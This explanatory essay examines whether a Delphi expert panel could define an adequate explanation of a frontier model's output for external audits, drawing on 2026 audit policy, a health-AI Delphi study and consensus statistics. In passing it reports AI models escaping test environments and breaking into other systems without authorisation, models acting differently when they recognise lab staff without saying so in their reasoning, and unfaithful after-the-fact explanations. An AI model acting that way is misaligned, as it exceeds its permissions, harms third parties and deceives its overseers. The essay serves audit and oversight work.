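# Using the Delphi method to define an adequate explanation of a frontier model's output in external audits

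## The Delphi method, external audits and explanations of model outputs

The Delphi method collects the judgement of a group of experts without having them meet. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire, send back an anonymous summary of the answers, and ask everyone to answer again, usually two or three times. The method began in the early Cold War as a way to forecast military technology. Medical researchers now often use it to agree on guidelines and definitions.

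In an external audit, a body outside the developer assesses the developer's AI systems or safety claims against stated criteria. Part of the audit may depend on why a model gave a particular answer or took a particular action. The developer, or the model itself, will usually have an explanation, and the auditor has to decide whether it is good enough to rely on. As of December 2026, auditors have no agreed definition of an adequate explanation. A Delphi panel might be able to write one, but nobody appears to have published a Delphi study on this exact question, so the evidence on whether it would work has to come from similar cases.

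### How a Delphi runs

The organisers start by choosing the panel, which matters because the result summarises the panellists' opinions. For a question about explanations of AI outputs, the panel might include auditors, researchers who study the inner workings of models, safety staff at the developers, regulators, and people affected by the models' decisions. Some organisers also ask panellists to rate their own expertise and give more weight to those who rate themselves highly. This practice is controversial because self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

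The facilitator, who runs the exercise, then sends the panel a first questionnaire, which often asks an open-ended question about what an adequate explanation of a model's action must contain. The facilitator sorts the replies, merges overlapping ones and turns them into a list of statements. Each statement is a candidate adequacy criterion, a condition that an explanation must meet before an auditor may rely on it. For example, a statement might read, "The explanation names at least one factor whose removal would have changed the action." Some organisers instead draft the statements themselves from the literature, which saves time but gives them a good deal of control over what the panel can agree on.

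Panellists rate each statement privately, say from 1 (unimportant) to 9 (essential). The facilitator knows who gave which rating, but the other panellists do not. In a face-to-face meeting, a senior or forceful person can sway the group, and people dislike publicly abandoning a position they have defended. Anonymity removes most of this pressure, but a panellist who learns that nine in ten colleagues disagree may still give way simply to fit in.

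Each Delphi round consists of a questionnaire, analysis of the answers, and feedback to the panellists, who all rate the statements again in the next round. The simplest feedback shows each panellist the group's median rating beside their own. Fuller feedback adds the spread of ratings and the panellists' written reasons, including those given by the minority.

Suppose that 20 people rate the statement above, and that the organisers require at least 80% of the panel to give it a 7 or higher for consensus. In the first round 12 people (60%) do, so the statement fails. After the feedback 16 people do, and it passes. Readers can't tell from the percentage whether the four who changed their ratings were persuaded by an argument or gave in to pressure from the majority. Now suppose instead that nobody changes their mind, but five of the eight people who rated the statement below 7 drop out before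 the second round. The count is then 12 out of 15, which is also 80%. Delphi researchers call such losses attrition, and readers can't detect them if a report gives only the final percentage.

The organisers should also set a stopping rule before they begin. They may stop after a set number of rounds, when enough statements have crossed the threshold, or when the answers are stable, meaning that they hardly change from one round to the next (there are several ways to measure this). Answers can be stable without consensus if the panel stays evenly split. If the organisers stop as soon as they reach consensus, some statements may have crossed the threshold only in the last round, and nobody will know whether agreement on them would have survived another.

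A conventional Delphi takes several months and sometimes years. Researchers have developed a fast-track version for public health crises that produces results within three weeks. Some online platforms drop rounds, so panellists can watch the group's answers shift and revise their own at any time. The roundless design is convenient, but it makes it harder to check whether agreement lasts because there are no fixed points at which to compare the same person's answers.

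### Forecasts and definitions

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They disliked the name because it suggested oracles. In the best-known early trial, seven experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their estimates moved closer together over five questionnaires. Dalkey and Helmer described the trial in the journal *Management Science* in 1963.

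Nobody ever tested that estimate. Most forecasts, though, can eventually be compared with what happened, so the accuracy of a forecasting Delphi can be checked without relying on the panel's judgement. Basu and Schroeder reported in 1977 on a panel that predicted a new product's sales over its first two years with an error of 3 to 4%, compared with 10 to 15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured guesswork. This is one favourable case, and the method's overall record is mixed.

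In a definitional Delphi, a panel decides what should count as, for example, a disease, a well-reported trial or an adequate explanation. No later event will prove the panel right. Two competent panels could settle on different criteria for an adequate explanation without either being wrong in the way a sales forecast can be. Agreement is therefore both the product of the exercise and the main sign of its quality, but it is a weak sign because, if the panelists all shared a misconception at the start, further rounds may only make them surer of it.

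Some failures in a definition can still be detected. An organiser can apply the finished criterion to cases where the cause of the output is already known, and check whether it accepts explanations that are plainly wrong. Two auditors can apply it separately to the same material and compare verdicts. A second panel, with different employers and training, can answer the same questionnaire. A criterion that passes all these tests is at least usable, though not necessarily correct, and that may be enough for an auditor. Where values are at stake, some organisers use a variant called the Policy Delphi. Instead of seeking agreement, they set out the competing positions and the arguments for each, and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

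### External audits in December 2026

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest account of what an audit of a frontier developer should be. They propose that an outside body with secure access to non-public information check whether the developer's safety and security claims are true and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They define frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. It also covers the whole company, because a company can be careless even if its model looks harmless.

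Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge levels three and four not yet achievable.

Such audits became something like national policy in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Under the two-page text, each company should run internal controls that monitor what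 its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each assess whether these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive their reports and make sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into regulation later. Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. The signatories, which now include SpaceX in place of xAI after SpaceX absorbed it, agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026",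 according to a White House statement quoted in the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

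The description of the outside auditor's job changed slightly between September and December. In the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, the auditor monitors model safety. An auditor can do much of the first job with records and interviews, but monitoring requires looking at what the models did, and the auditor will eventually want to know why they did it.

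California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) credit the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but say California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in a July 2026 note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

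By the end of 2026 six companies should have auditors, and by 2028 some of them will be legally required to undergo audits. It is much less clear what standards the auditors will apply. In January Brundage and colleagues called the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent", and noted that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In September Krywko reported, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit entails. The accord did not set one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence or include a rule on conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs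 a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these things out, and the December deadlines do not add them.

The field has no detailed set of audit criteria that everyone accepts, let alone one for explanations, but there are partial exceptions. Desai mentions a joint offering from the professional body for American accountants and the company AIUC. It pairs a standard examination of a firm's data controls with a certification for AI agents, which includes technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. Auditors can use its criteria, but it is only one private scheme.

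Mascellino recounts that, before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other people's systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. An auditor reviewing such a case needs an explanation of the model's output because the right repair depends on whether the model misidentified the target as part of the test, or identified it as real and carried on.

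A Delphi would fit this setting imperfectly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, while a conventional panel needs months to agree on a criterion. They also want audit criteria to be protected against gaming, but a Delphi normally ends with published criteria that a developer can read and train towards. Both difficulties are manageable if the panel sets only general conditions and leaves the particular test cases to the auditor.

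### Three explanations of one deleted file

An invented case shows what the panel would have to judge. A company gives a model access to a shared drive and asks it to tidy a project folder containing two files of survey results, labelled "March" and "final". The model deletes the March file, which turns out to be the only copy of that month's data.

When asked why, the model answers that the March file duplicated the final one. This answer is the model's stated reasoning, the kind of explanation that is easiest to obtain and read. Stated reasoning comes in two forms, which auditors should distinguish. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and those steps can be part of what produced the action. An answer given after the action is a reconstruction that played no part in producing it, and the model may generate it in much the same way as it would generate a plausible account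 of somebody else's mistake.

The auditor can also build a list of influential inputs. One way is to restore the folder, rerun the task many times with one input removed, and count how often the model still deletes the March file. Suppose the model deletes it in 92 of 100 runs when nothing has changed, and in 90 when the final file, which the March file supposedly duplicates, is removed. When the auditor instead removes a warning that the drive is nearly full, the model deletes the March file in only 8 runs. If influence is the drop in the number of deletions, the warning scores 84 and the final file scores 2.

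This result contradicts the model's explanation. If the model had deleted the file because it was a duplicate, removing the other copy should have prevented the deletion. An intervention test consists of changing the factor that an explanation cites and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies, and the model's explanation fails it. The explanation is comprehensible, since any reader can follow it, but it is not faithful, because it does not correctly report what caused the deletion.

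Lists of inputs also have faults. If the disk warning had appeared in both the user's instructions and the drive's status message, the model would still have deleted the file after either one was removed. Each warning would therefore score close to zero, even though together they led to the deletion. The list also omits the steps between the inputs and the output. It ranks the disk warning first but doesn't show how a nearly full disk led the model to delete this file instead of a larger, more obviously useless one.

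That requires an account drawn from the model's internal workings. A researcher with access to the model records its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works, and looks for patterns that go with particular ideas. Here the researcher might find a pattern that appears when the model reads the disk warning and that makes a delete command more likely. When the researcher suppresses the pattern, the model leaves the file alone. The researcher might also find no trace of the model comparing the contents of the two files. This could be the most faithful of the three accounts, but in its raw form it is many thousands of numbers, and no auditor can read it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, made a similar complaint about documents when he told Krywko that giving an auditor a million of them has the same effect as giving none.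 The auditor instead gets the researcher's one-sentence summary, "pressure on disk space drove the deletion", which can itself be mistaken.

There is some evidence that models' written reasoning leaves things out. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is "no longer visible" in newer models. Someone who read only the newer models' reasoning would find it clear but miss something that had shaped the answer. This omission is especially troubling for auditors, because a model might recognise them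 too.

An auditor's access to the model determines which of these explanations they can check. Anyone who can talk to the model can ask it for its reasons. To repeat runs, an auditor needs the original materials and enough use of the model to get stable counts. An internal account requires the model's weights or something close to them. Brundage and colleagues would grant access to model internals in proportion to the level of assurance the audit is meant to give. Until auditors have that access, they will be reading internal accounts that the developer has prepared and that they cannot reproduce.

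A Delphi panel could endorse a false explanation, such as the first one given for the deleted file. Shown only the sentence about duplicates, experts could well agree on a high rating in every round, because it is short and relevant and gives the sort of reason a careful colleague would give. Whether an explanation is faithful is a fact about the model, so auditors have to find it out by testing rather than by a vote. Tests cannot settle how much is enough, so somebody has to choose conventions for whether a drop from 92 deletions to 40 would have vindicated the model's explanation, how many runs an auditor should demand, and how much of the internal account a non-specialist must be able to follow.

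## The health-AI Delphi on what makes an explanation good

The closest anyone has come to putting such questions to a panel is in medicine. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues ran a Delphi on what an explanation is when an AI system advises on health care, and on what makes an explanation good (*Explainable AI*, 2024). The journal *AI and Ethics* published the study in 2025, but the figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

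The study began with a literature search that found 1,052 papers. It reviewed 61 of them, and about half of those defined an explanation or listed the qualities a good one should have. The first questionnaire was based on this material. The study then invited 135 people from three groups: clinicians and other health professionals, AI developers (including statisticians and data scientists), and theorists of explanation, such as psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars. Only 39 took part. The panel had almost equal numbers of clinicians and developers, and fewer theorists. Most panellists had worked on explainable AI for two to six years.

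Some of the people invited had written papers found in the literature search, so they may have been inclined to see the list of good qualities drawn from that literature as complete. Panellists did find it "quite complete" and proposed only one addition.

Seventeen regulators were also invited, but none responded. The panel therefore included nobody from the profession whose work is closest to an auditor's, which is to check a system that somebody else built and wants to sell. The study design did not include patients either.

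Of the 39 panellists, 7 answered only the first round, 14 only the second, and 18 both. Nearly half of the 32 people in round 2 had therefore not been among the 25 in round 1, so percentages could change between rounds without anyone changing their mind. Kyrimi and colleagues sent panellists a shorter, revised list of items, but don't mention sending them a summary of the group's ratings. The study is a useful two-wave survey of expert opinion, but it can't show whether agreement lasts, because measures of stability need the same people to answer twice.

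### A definition without a final vote

In round 1, Kyrimi and colleagues asked panellists to rate fragments of published definitions of an explanation from 1 to 7. Each fragment described what kind of thing an explanation is, what the process of explaining aims to achieve, or what purpose the explanation serves. Many panellists found this difficult. Kyrimi and colleagues reported an overwhelming impression that this part of the questionnaire was incomprehensible because it wrongly assumed that a single definition exists. Panellists objected that what counts as an explanation depends on who is using it and why.

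The round 2 definition was far more abstract and described an explanation as "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". The user could be a doctor, patient, lawyer or regulator, the purpose could be anything from debugging the model to checking a decision for bias, and the type of output was left open. The panel liked this definition better, and 69% rated it 5 or 6. A definition this broad is hard to disagree with, though, and panellists complained that it was vague. One pointed out that it did not distinguish the explanation from the prediction. (An accurate diagnosis also helps a doctor achieve a purpose.) Another wanted less about what the user might do with the decision and more about how the AI had reached it.

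The researchers then sorted these comments by theme and wrote the final definition themselves. It defines an explanation as a tool intended to give a user insight into the function of a model "designed for a specific purpose" and the reason for a particular output. They report no further vote, so the 69% refers to the earlier wording that this definition replaced.

The new sentence also means something different. In round 2, "purpose" meant the user's reason for wanting an explanation. In the table that expands the final definition, the "specific purpose" is what the AI was designed to do, and the user is whoever operates the AI. Panellists had insisted that an explanation depends on who wants it and why. As that table explains it, the final definition omits the reason for wanting an explanation and counts only operators as users, which leaves out the lawyers and regulators of round 2, and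 auditors too. This was probably unintentional. Another vote is ordinarily held to catch such changes, and a panel that saw the new wording might well have noticed this one.

Sun, Hossain and Harris (2025) used a Delphi to define AI itself in *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics*. They surveyed 34 people and then a second panel of 63, and counted support of 50% or more as shared agreement. They too wrote the definition after the last round and report no vote on it. Two thirds of the second panel had wanted to delete "given a complex goal" from the starting definition, but the published one ends with "to achieve the given goal".

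Editing statements after the last survey round can be harmless if readers can see the changes. *Changes Made After the Last Delphi Survey Round*, a table from another Delphi on medical AI, shows each original statement beside its final wording and gives a reason for the change. One edit only adds examples of the stakeholders who should share responsibility. An audit criterion probably needs more protection, because a developer and an auditor may later argue over a single word. The panel should therefore vote on the exact text.

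### Eighteen attributes and 32 voters

The list of good qualities, which Kyrimi and colleagues call attributes, went more smoothly. Round 1 began with 21 attributes from the literature. Seventeen went through to round 2 because more than 70% of panellists rated them 5 or higher, and the panel added one, making 18. Round 2 used stricter labels. An attribute was "important and critical" if at least 80% of panellists rated it 5 or higher, "desirable but not essential" if at least 60% but less than 80% did, and not important if less than 60% did. No attribute fell below 60%.

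The paper gives percentages but not vote counts. The counts in this table are reconstructed from those percentages, which is possible because each one matches a whole number of votes out of 32.

| Attribute | Rated 5 to 7 | Votes of 32 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Important and critical** | | | |
| Purpose aware | 97% | 31 | Fits a specific purpose |
| Comprehensible | 94% | 30 | Clear to its users |
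| Informative | 94% | 30 | Closes the user's gap in knowledge |
| User aware | 91% | 29 | Fits the user's needs and abilities |
| Domain aware | 91% | 29 | Uses the terms of the field |
| Communicates uncertainty | 91% | 29 | Tells the user how certain the prediction is |
| Context aware | 88% | 28 | Relevant to the decision at hand |
| Faithful | 84% | 27 | Accurately matches the system's mapping from inputs to outputs |
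| Objective | 81% | 26 | Leaves little room for subjective interpretation |
| **Desirable but not essential** | | | |
| Selected | 65% to 80% | 21 to 25 | Specific, without the complete cause of an event |
| Robust | 75% | 24 | Withstands small input changes that leave the output alone |
| Interactive | 75% | 24 | Works like a conversation and adapts |
| Causal | 72% | 23 | Gives relevant causal information |
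| Transparent | 72% | 23 | Helps the user follow the system's logic and perhaps spot errors |
| Contrastive | 72% | 23 | Answers "Why x and not y?" |
| Evaluative | 66% | 21 | Gives evidence for and against a human judgement |
| Time aware | 66% | 21 | Fits the time the user has |
| Counterfactual | 66% | 21 | Answers "What would happen if?" |

Reaching 80% takes 26 of the 32 votes. "Faithful" received 27. If two of those panellists had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have had 25 votes, or 78%, and been listed as not essential. "Objective" received 26, so losing one vote would have put it on the same list.

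Five people did not rate "faithful" 5 or higher, and the published figures don't show how many of them had also answered round 1. Support among the 18 returning panellists could have been as low as 72% (13 out of 18) if all five had, or as high as 100% if all five were newcomers. It is therefore unclear whether "faithful" had consensus among the people who went through the whole Delphi.

"Comprehensible" finished ahead of "faithful", by 94% to 84%, but this doesn't show that the experts preferred a clear explanation to a true one. The gap is only three votes and could easily be chance. The pattern most favourable to a real difference is that three people rated "comprehensible" high and "faithful" low, and nobody did the reverse. Even then, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four, as often as three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. The questionnaire also didn't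 ask panellists to trade one attribute against the other. Someone who gave "faithful" a 7 and "comprehensible" a 5 added one vote to each, despite rating "faithful" higher.

The order of the list matters less to an auditor than the fact that an explanation can do well on eight of the nine critical attributes and still be false. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) handles this better. It treats correspondence to the system's actual reasoning as a basic requirement, because an invented explanation can mislead people and so be worse than none. An assessor using the scoresheet records whether the explanations are reliable and what steps someone took to make them so. An audit criterion likewise needs to require faithfulness first, then use the other qualities to choose among the explanations that meet that requirement.

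The panel's definition of "faithful" is also fairly weak, since it only requires an explanation to match the mapping from inputs to outputs. This rules out the false story about the duplicate file, but not an account that names the right inputs and is wrong about what the model did with them.

### Why causal explanations scored low

Most of the attributes that would help an auditor check an explanation are in the lower group. "Counterfactual" is tied for last, although an intervention test requires a counterfactual claim.

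The comments suggest why. Panellists told Kyrimi and colleagues that causal, contrastive and counterfactual explanations depend on the context and are not always feasible. Many of the developers said this about causal explanations, since many machine-learning models are not causal models. Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that causality should count as critical wherever it is achievable. The panel did not vote for that, but may have meant it. Panellists had only one rating to express both how important an attribute is and how practical it is, and some seem to have rated practicality. A future questionnaire could easily ask for a separate rating of each.

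How much the developers' objection applies to audits depends on which causes they had in mind. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) argues that current methods can help describe how a model works but are limited in what they can reveal about biological mechanisms and cause and effect. That is a serious limitation for a doctor who wants to know what is making a patient ill. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) separate two questions that a rejected loan applicant might ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". An auditor is asking the first kind of question, about the system. Even a model that has learned only correlations has causes for its outputs, and anyone who can change its inputs and rerun it can look for them, though this may be slow and expensive with a frontier model.

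The study can't show whether developers lowered the rating for "causal", because the paper reports that there were too few panellists to compare developers' ratings with clinicians'.

### Choosing between two explanations

In round 2 the panellists also looked at two medical cases, each with two explanations that differed in complexity and content, and chose the explanation they preferred. In the first case 88% chose explanation B, and in the second 72% did (28 and 23 people, if all 32 answered). Kyrimi and colleagues describe explanation B as more comprehensible and informative.

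Panellists then gave their reasons by picking from the same list of attributes they had just rated. They most often chose that an explanation was informative, comprehensible and open about the model's confidence, all of which had scored above 90% in the ratings. The paper notes this match, but it is weak support for the list, because people tend to choose what they have just called important.

In their own words, panellists asked for more visual explanations, suggestions for possible actions, and details of the training data and of the population the model was meant for. None of these was on the list, despite a literature review and a full round of ratings, and panellists raised them only after seeing an actual explanation. They also often asked for more interaction, such as the chance to ask a follow-up question, though they had rated "interactive" only "desirable" as an abstract quality.

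The study reports no test of whether either explanation was true of its model, so the votes can only reflect what a reader could see on the page. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) set out to show that people are more satisfied with an explanation than without one, regardless of its quality. Martens and colleagues describe how such satisfaction could do harm in a clinic, where a doctor might follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even though the model itself does not. The organisers of an audit panel need to know which explanations are true before the panel votes on them, or the vote will show only which ones are persuasive.

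### Adequate for whom?

The pragmatist view in philosophy supports the panellists who rejected a single definition in round 1. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarises this view, on which an explanation is an answer to somebody's question. People ask for different things in different contexts, so no explanation is ideal in all of them. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) applies this to medicine, where an explanation is most meaningful if it lets a clinician work out what to change to improve a patient's outcome. If the pragmatists are right, a panel that votes on "an adequate explanation" without specifying whose question it should answer is voting on an incomplete question.

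Clinical use can require surprisingly little explanation. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) argues that doctors don't need an explanation of the inner algorithm. Doctors routinely prescribe common antidepressants without knowing precisely how they work, because they know the risks and benefits. One AI system was excellent at telling moles from melanomas as long as it had good photographs. A doctor using it needs to know that it depends on photo quality, so they can disregard the result when the picture is poor. Understanding the mathematics would not change that decision. The paper also ties the amount of explanation needed to the stakes, with less required for a fungal nail than for a heart attack.

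An auditor could not accept those terms. A doctor uses the explanation to decide how far to trust one recommendation, and can also examine the patient and order other tests, whereas an auditor is assessing the model itself. Martens and colleagues expect auditors and regulators to need formal, rigorous documentation, which may conflict with end users' desire for simplicity and developers' desire for efficiency.

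Regulators described their needs elsewhere. In March 2025, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop with its own staff and people from industry, the health service and universities. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not a formal policy position, records that regulators need proof that a system is safe, including the details behind its decisions. Clinicians need to be sure that a suggestion fits known medical practice, and most patients want a readable, non-technical explanation of how decisions about their health are reached. The participants recommended that the regulator consider separate explainability criteria for each group of users.

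That recommendation is also a good reply to the objection. If adequacy depends on the purpose, the organisers can specify the purpose before anyone votes, and a panel could then, in principle, agree. Standards bodies already work this way. Winikoff and colleagues describe P7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, which has a separate scale for each of five groups: end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The scale for end users starts at 0, for no transparency. At level 3 the system can answer "why?" questions about specific cases, and at level 5 it explains itself continuously and adapts to the user. *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers a single use. A healthcare organisation picks the types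 of explanation that matter most to a patient with that diagnosis, including the reasoning behind the result, its consequences and whom to ask about it, and documents its reasons for choosing them.

"For auditors" would still be too broad a purpose. P7001 separates people who certify a system from people who investigate an accident. A certifier wants to know how the model behaves in general, while an investigator wants to know why it deleted a particular file. Audits also differ in the resources they require. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's resources. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model when the goal was to measure how differently it treated two groups of people. Access to the model's internals was decisive when the goal was to detect whether a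 developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A criterion written for one of these audits could be needlessly strict or far too lax for the other.

Panellists also may not stick to the purpose they are given. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people kept adopting the viewpoints of roles other than their own. A developer on the panel may read "adequate for an incident investigation" at the top of the questionnaire and be thinking about debugging again by item twelve. Repeating the purpose beside every item would be tedious, but it would probably help.

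### What an auditor could borrow

The health study's finding that carries over best to audits is that a good explanation depends on its purpose. This was the panel's main complaint in round 1 and its highest-rated attribute in round 2, with 31 of 32 votes, and it isn't specific to medicine. Openness about uncertainty should also carry over, but while a clinician wants to know the model's confidence in its prediction, an auditor wants to know how confident anyone can be in the explanation, for example how many reruns support it.

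Other attributes would rank differently for auditors. "Objective" made the top group by a single vote, but auditors especially need it, since two of them should be able to read the same explanation and reach the same verdict. "Robust" would probably move up too, because an auditor who repeats the analysis and gets a different explanation can't rely on either.

Being "selected" might even count against an explanation in an audit. A busy clinician is glad to get the main cause without all the others, but in an audit the developer may be the one choosing which causes to give. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller loan request. The bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Its explanation is specific, easy to follow and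 may be entirely accurate. None of the 18 attributes deals directly with deliberate omission, perhaps because the panel was thinking about tools that help their users and had little reason to consider concealment.

Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that their definition can apply to other disciplines. For frontier audits, it would need at least a broader concept of the user and a condition about what the auditor can verify. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They could not have applied a criterion that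 required them to rerun that model, even if a panel of experts had agreed on it. A panel that defines the purpose of an explanation therefore also has to specify what access the auditor will have, and what the auditor should conclude if the developer refuses that access.

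## A twelve-person panel and the measures of agreement and stability

Only 18 of the 39 panellists in the health-AI Delphi answered both rounds. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, studied a smaller panel to learn how an organiser can tell when a Delphi should stop. They emailed eight statements about teamwork between health professions to 12 students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy. In each of three rounds, the students rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", ranked the statements by importance, and could add comments. Before rounds 2 and 3, they saw the group's percentages and median ranks, along with anonymous feedback on the range of views.

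### Twelve students and eight statements

Statement 1 was "Role definition is a significant factor underpinning successful teamwork."

| Round | Strongly agree | Agree | No opinion | Disagree | Mean importance rank (1 is highest) | Standard deviation of the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 8% | 8% | 3.33 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 2.20 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.60 |

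The two students who had not agreed in round 1 had agreed by round 3. The mean rank fell, so the group came to see the statement as more important. The standard deviation shrank by two thirds, so the students' rankings moved closer together, as they are supposed to in a Delphi.

Results for other statements were less consistent, partly because two students did not reply in round 2. Agreement with statement 3 went from 58% to 70% and back to 58%. Seven students agreed in every round, and the percentage changed only because the number of replies went from 12 to 10 and back to 12. Both of the missing students disagreed with the statement when they returned. On statement 2, all ten students who replied in round 2 agreed, so an organiser who stopped then would have reported unanimity, but in round 3 one of the 12 students had no opinion.

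Holey and colleagues also rephrased some statements between rounds to move the group towards consensus, so a rise in agreement on those statements may partly be a response to the new wording. Five of the 12 students disagreed with statement 4 in round 1 and none did in round 3, but Holey and colleagues note that the statement had been misunderstood at first, so some students may have changed their answers only because they now understood it.

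### Agreement within one round

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure and the one most Delphi reports lead with:

Percentage agreement = 100 × (panellists who rate the item at or above the cut-off) / (panellists who rate the item)

Statement 3 shows how changing the denominator can alter the percentage agreement. The rating scale also affects it. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked 87 German patients who were waiting for a knee replacement to rate the same 19 treatment goals on three scales in one survey. They counted a goal as agreed if at least 75% of patients put it in the top category. Fourteen goals met this threshold on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point scale, and 15 on the nine-point scale, where 7, 8 and 9 all counted as the top category.

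Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, applied nine published definitions of consensus to the same ratings, taken from the last round of a Delphi on newborn care with 114 candidate outcomes. The strictest definition gave 5 agreed outcomes and the loosest gave 44. An organiser who picks the definition after seeing the ratings can therefore greatly change the length of the final list.

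Percentage agreement also leaves out how strongly the minority objects. With a cut-off of 7, a panellist who rates a criterion 6 counts the same as one who rates it 1. Many studies therefore add the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings:

Interquartile range = Q3 − Q1

A quarter of the ratings lie at or below Q1, and three quarters lie at or below Q3. A small interquartile range means that the middle half of the ratings are close together, but it may not reflect the ratings of a minority smaller than a quarter of the panel. If 16 of 20 panellists rate a criterion 8 and the other four rate it 1, the range is 0, the same as if all 20 had rated it 8. Those four could be the panel's only auditors. The range is also 0 if everyone rates the criterion 2, so it means little without the median.

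When panellists rank items instead of rating them, Kendall's W measures how similar their rankings are. Suppose that m panellists rank n items. Add up the ranks each item received, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all panellists give the same ranking, and 0 if every item has the same rank total. Holey and colleagues did not calculate W, but their mean ranks imply values of about 0.19 in round 1, 0.56 in round 2 and 0.68 in round 3. The students' rankings had little in common at first and were fairly similar by the last round.

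W depends only on the order in which panellists rank the criteria. They could rank eight criteria identically while half of them think all eight are essential and the other half think none is. Some organisers accept a statistically significant W as evidence of agreement, but the test only rules out rankings that are unrelated to each other. With 12 people and eight items, even the W of 0.19 from round 1 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

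### Change between rounds

All three of these measures compare panellists with one another at a single moment. Cohen's kappa can be used to compare each panellist's answer in one round with the same person's answer in the next:

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is (O − E) / (1 − E), where O is the share of panellists who gave the same answer in both rounds and E is the share who would have done so by chance, given how many people chose each answer in each round. Kappa is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and about 0 if matches are no more common than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, which suits ranks because moving an item from second to third place is a smaller change than moving it to eighth.

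Holey and colleagues calculated weighted kappas for the importance ranks. For statement 1, kappa was 0.64 between rounds 1 and 2 and 0.84 between rounds 2 and 3. The group ranked statement 7 first in every round, but individual students changed where they ranked it, and its kappa between rounds 1 and 2 was only 0.31, the lowest in the study.

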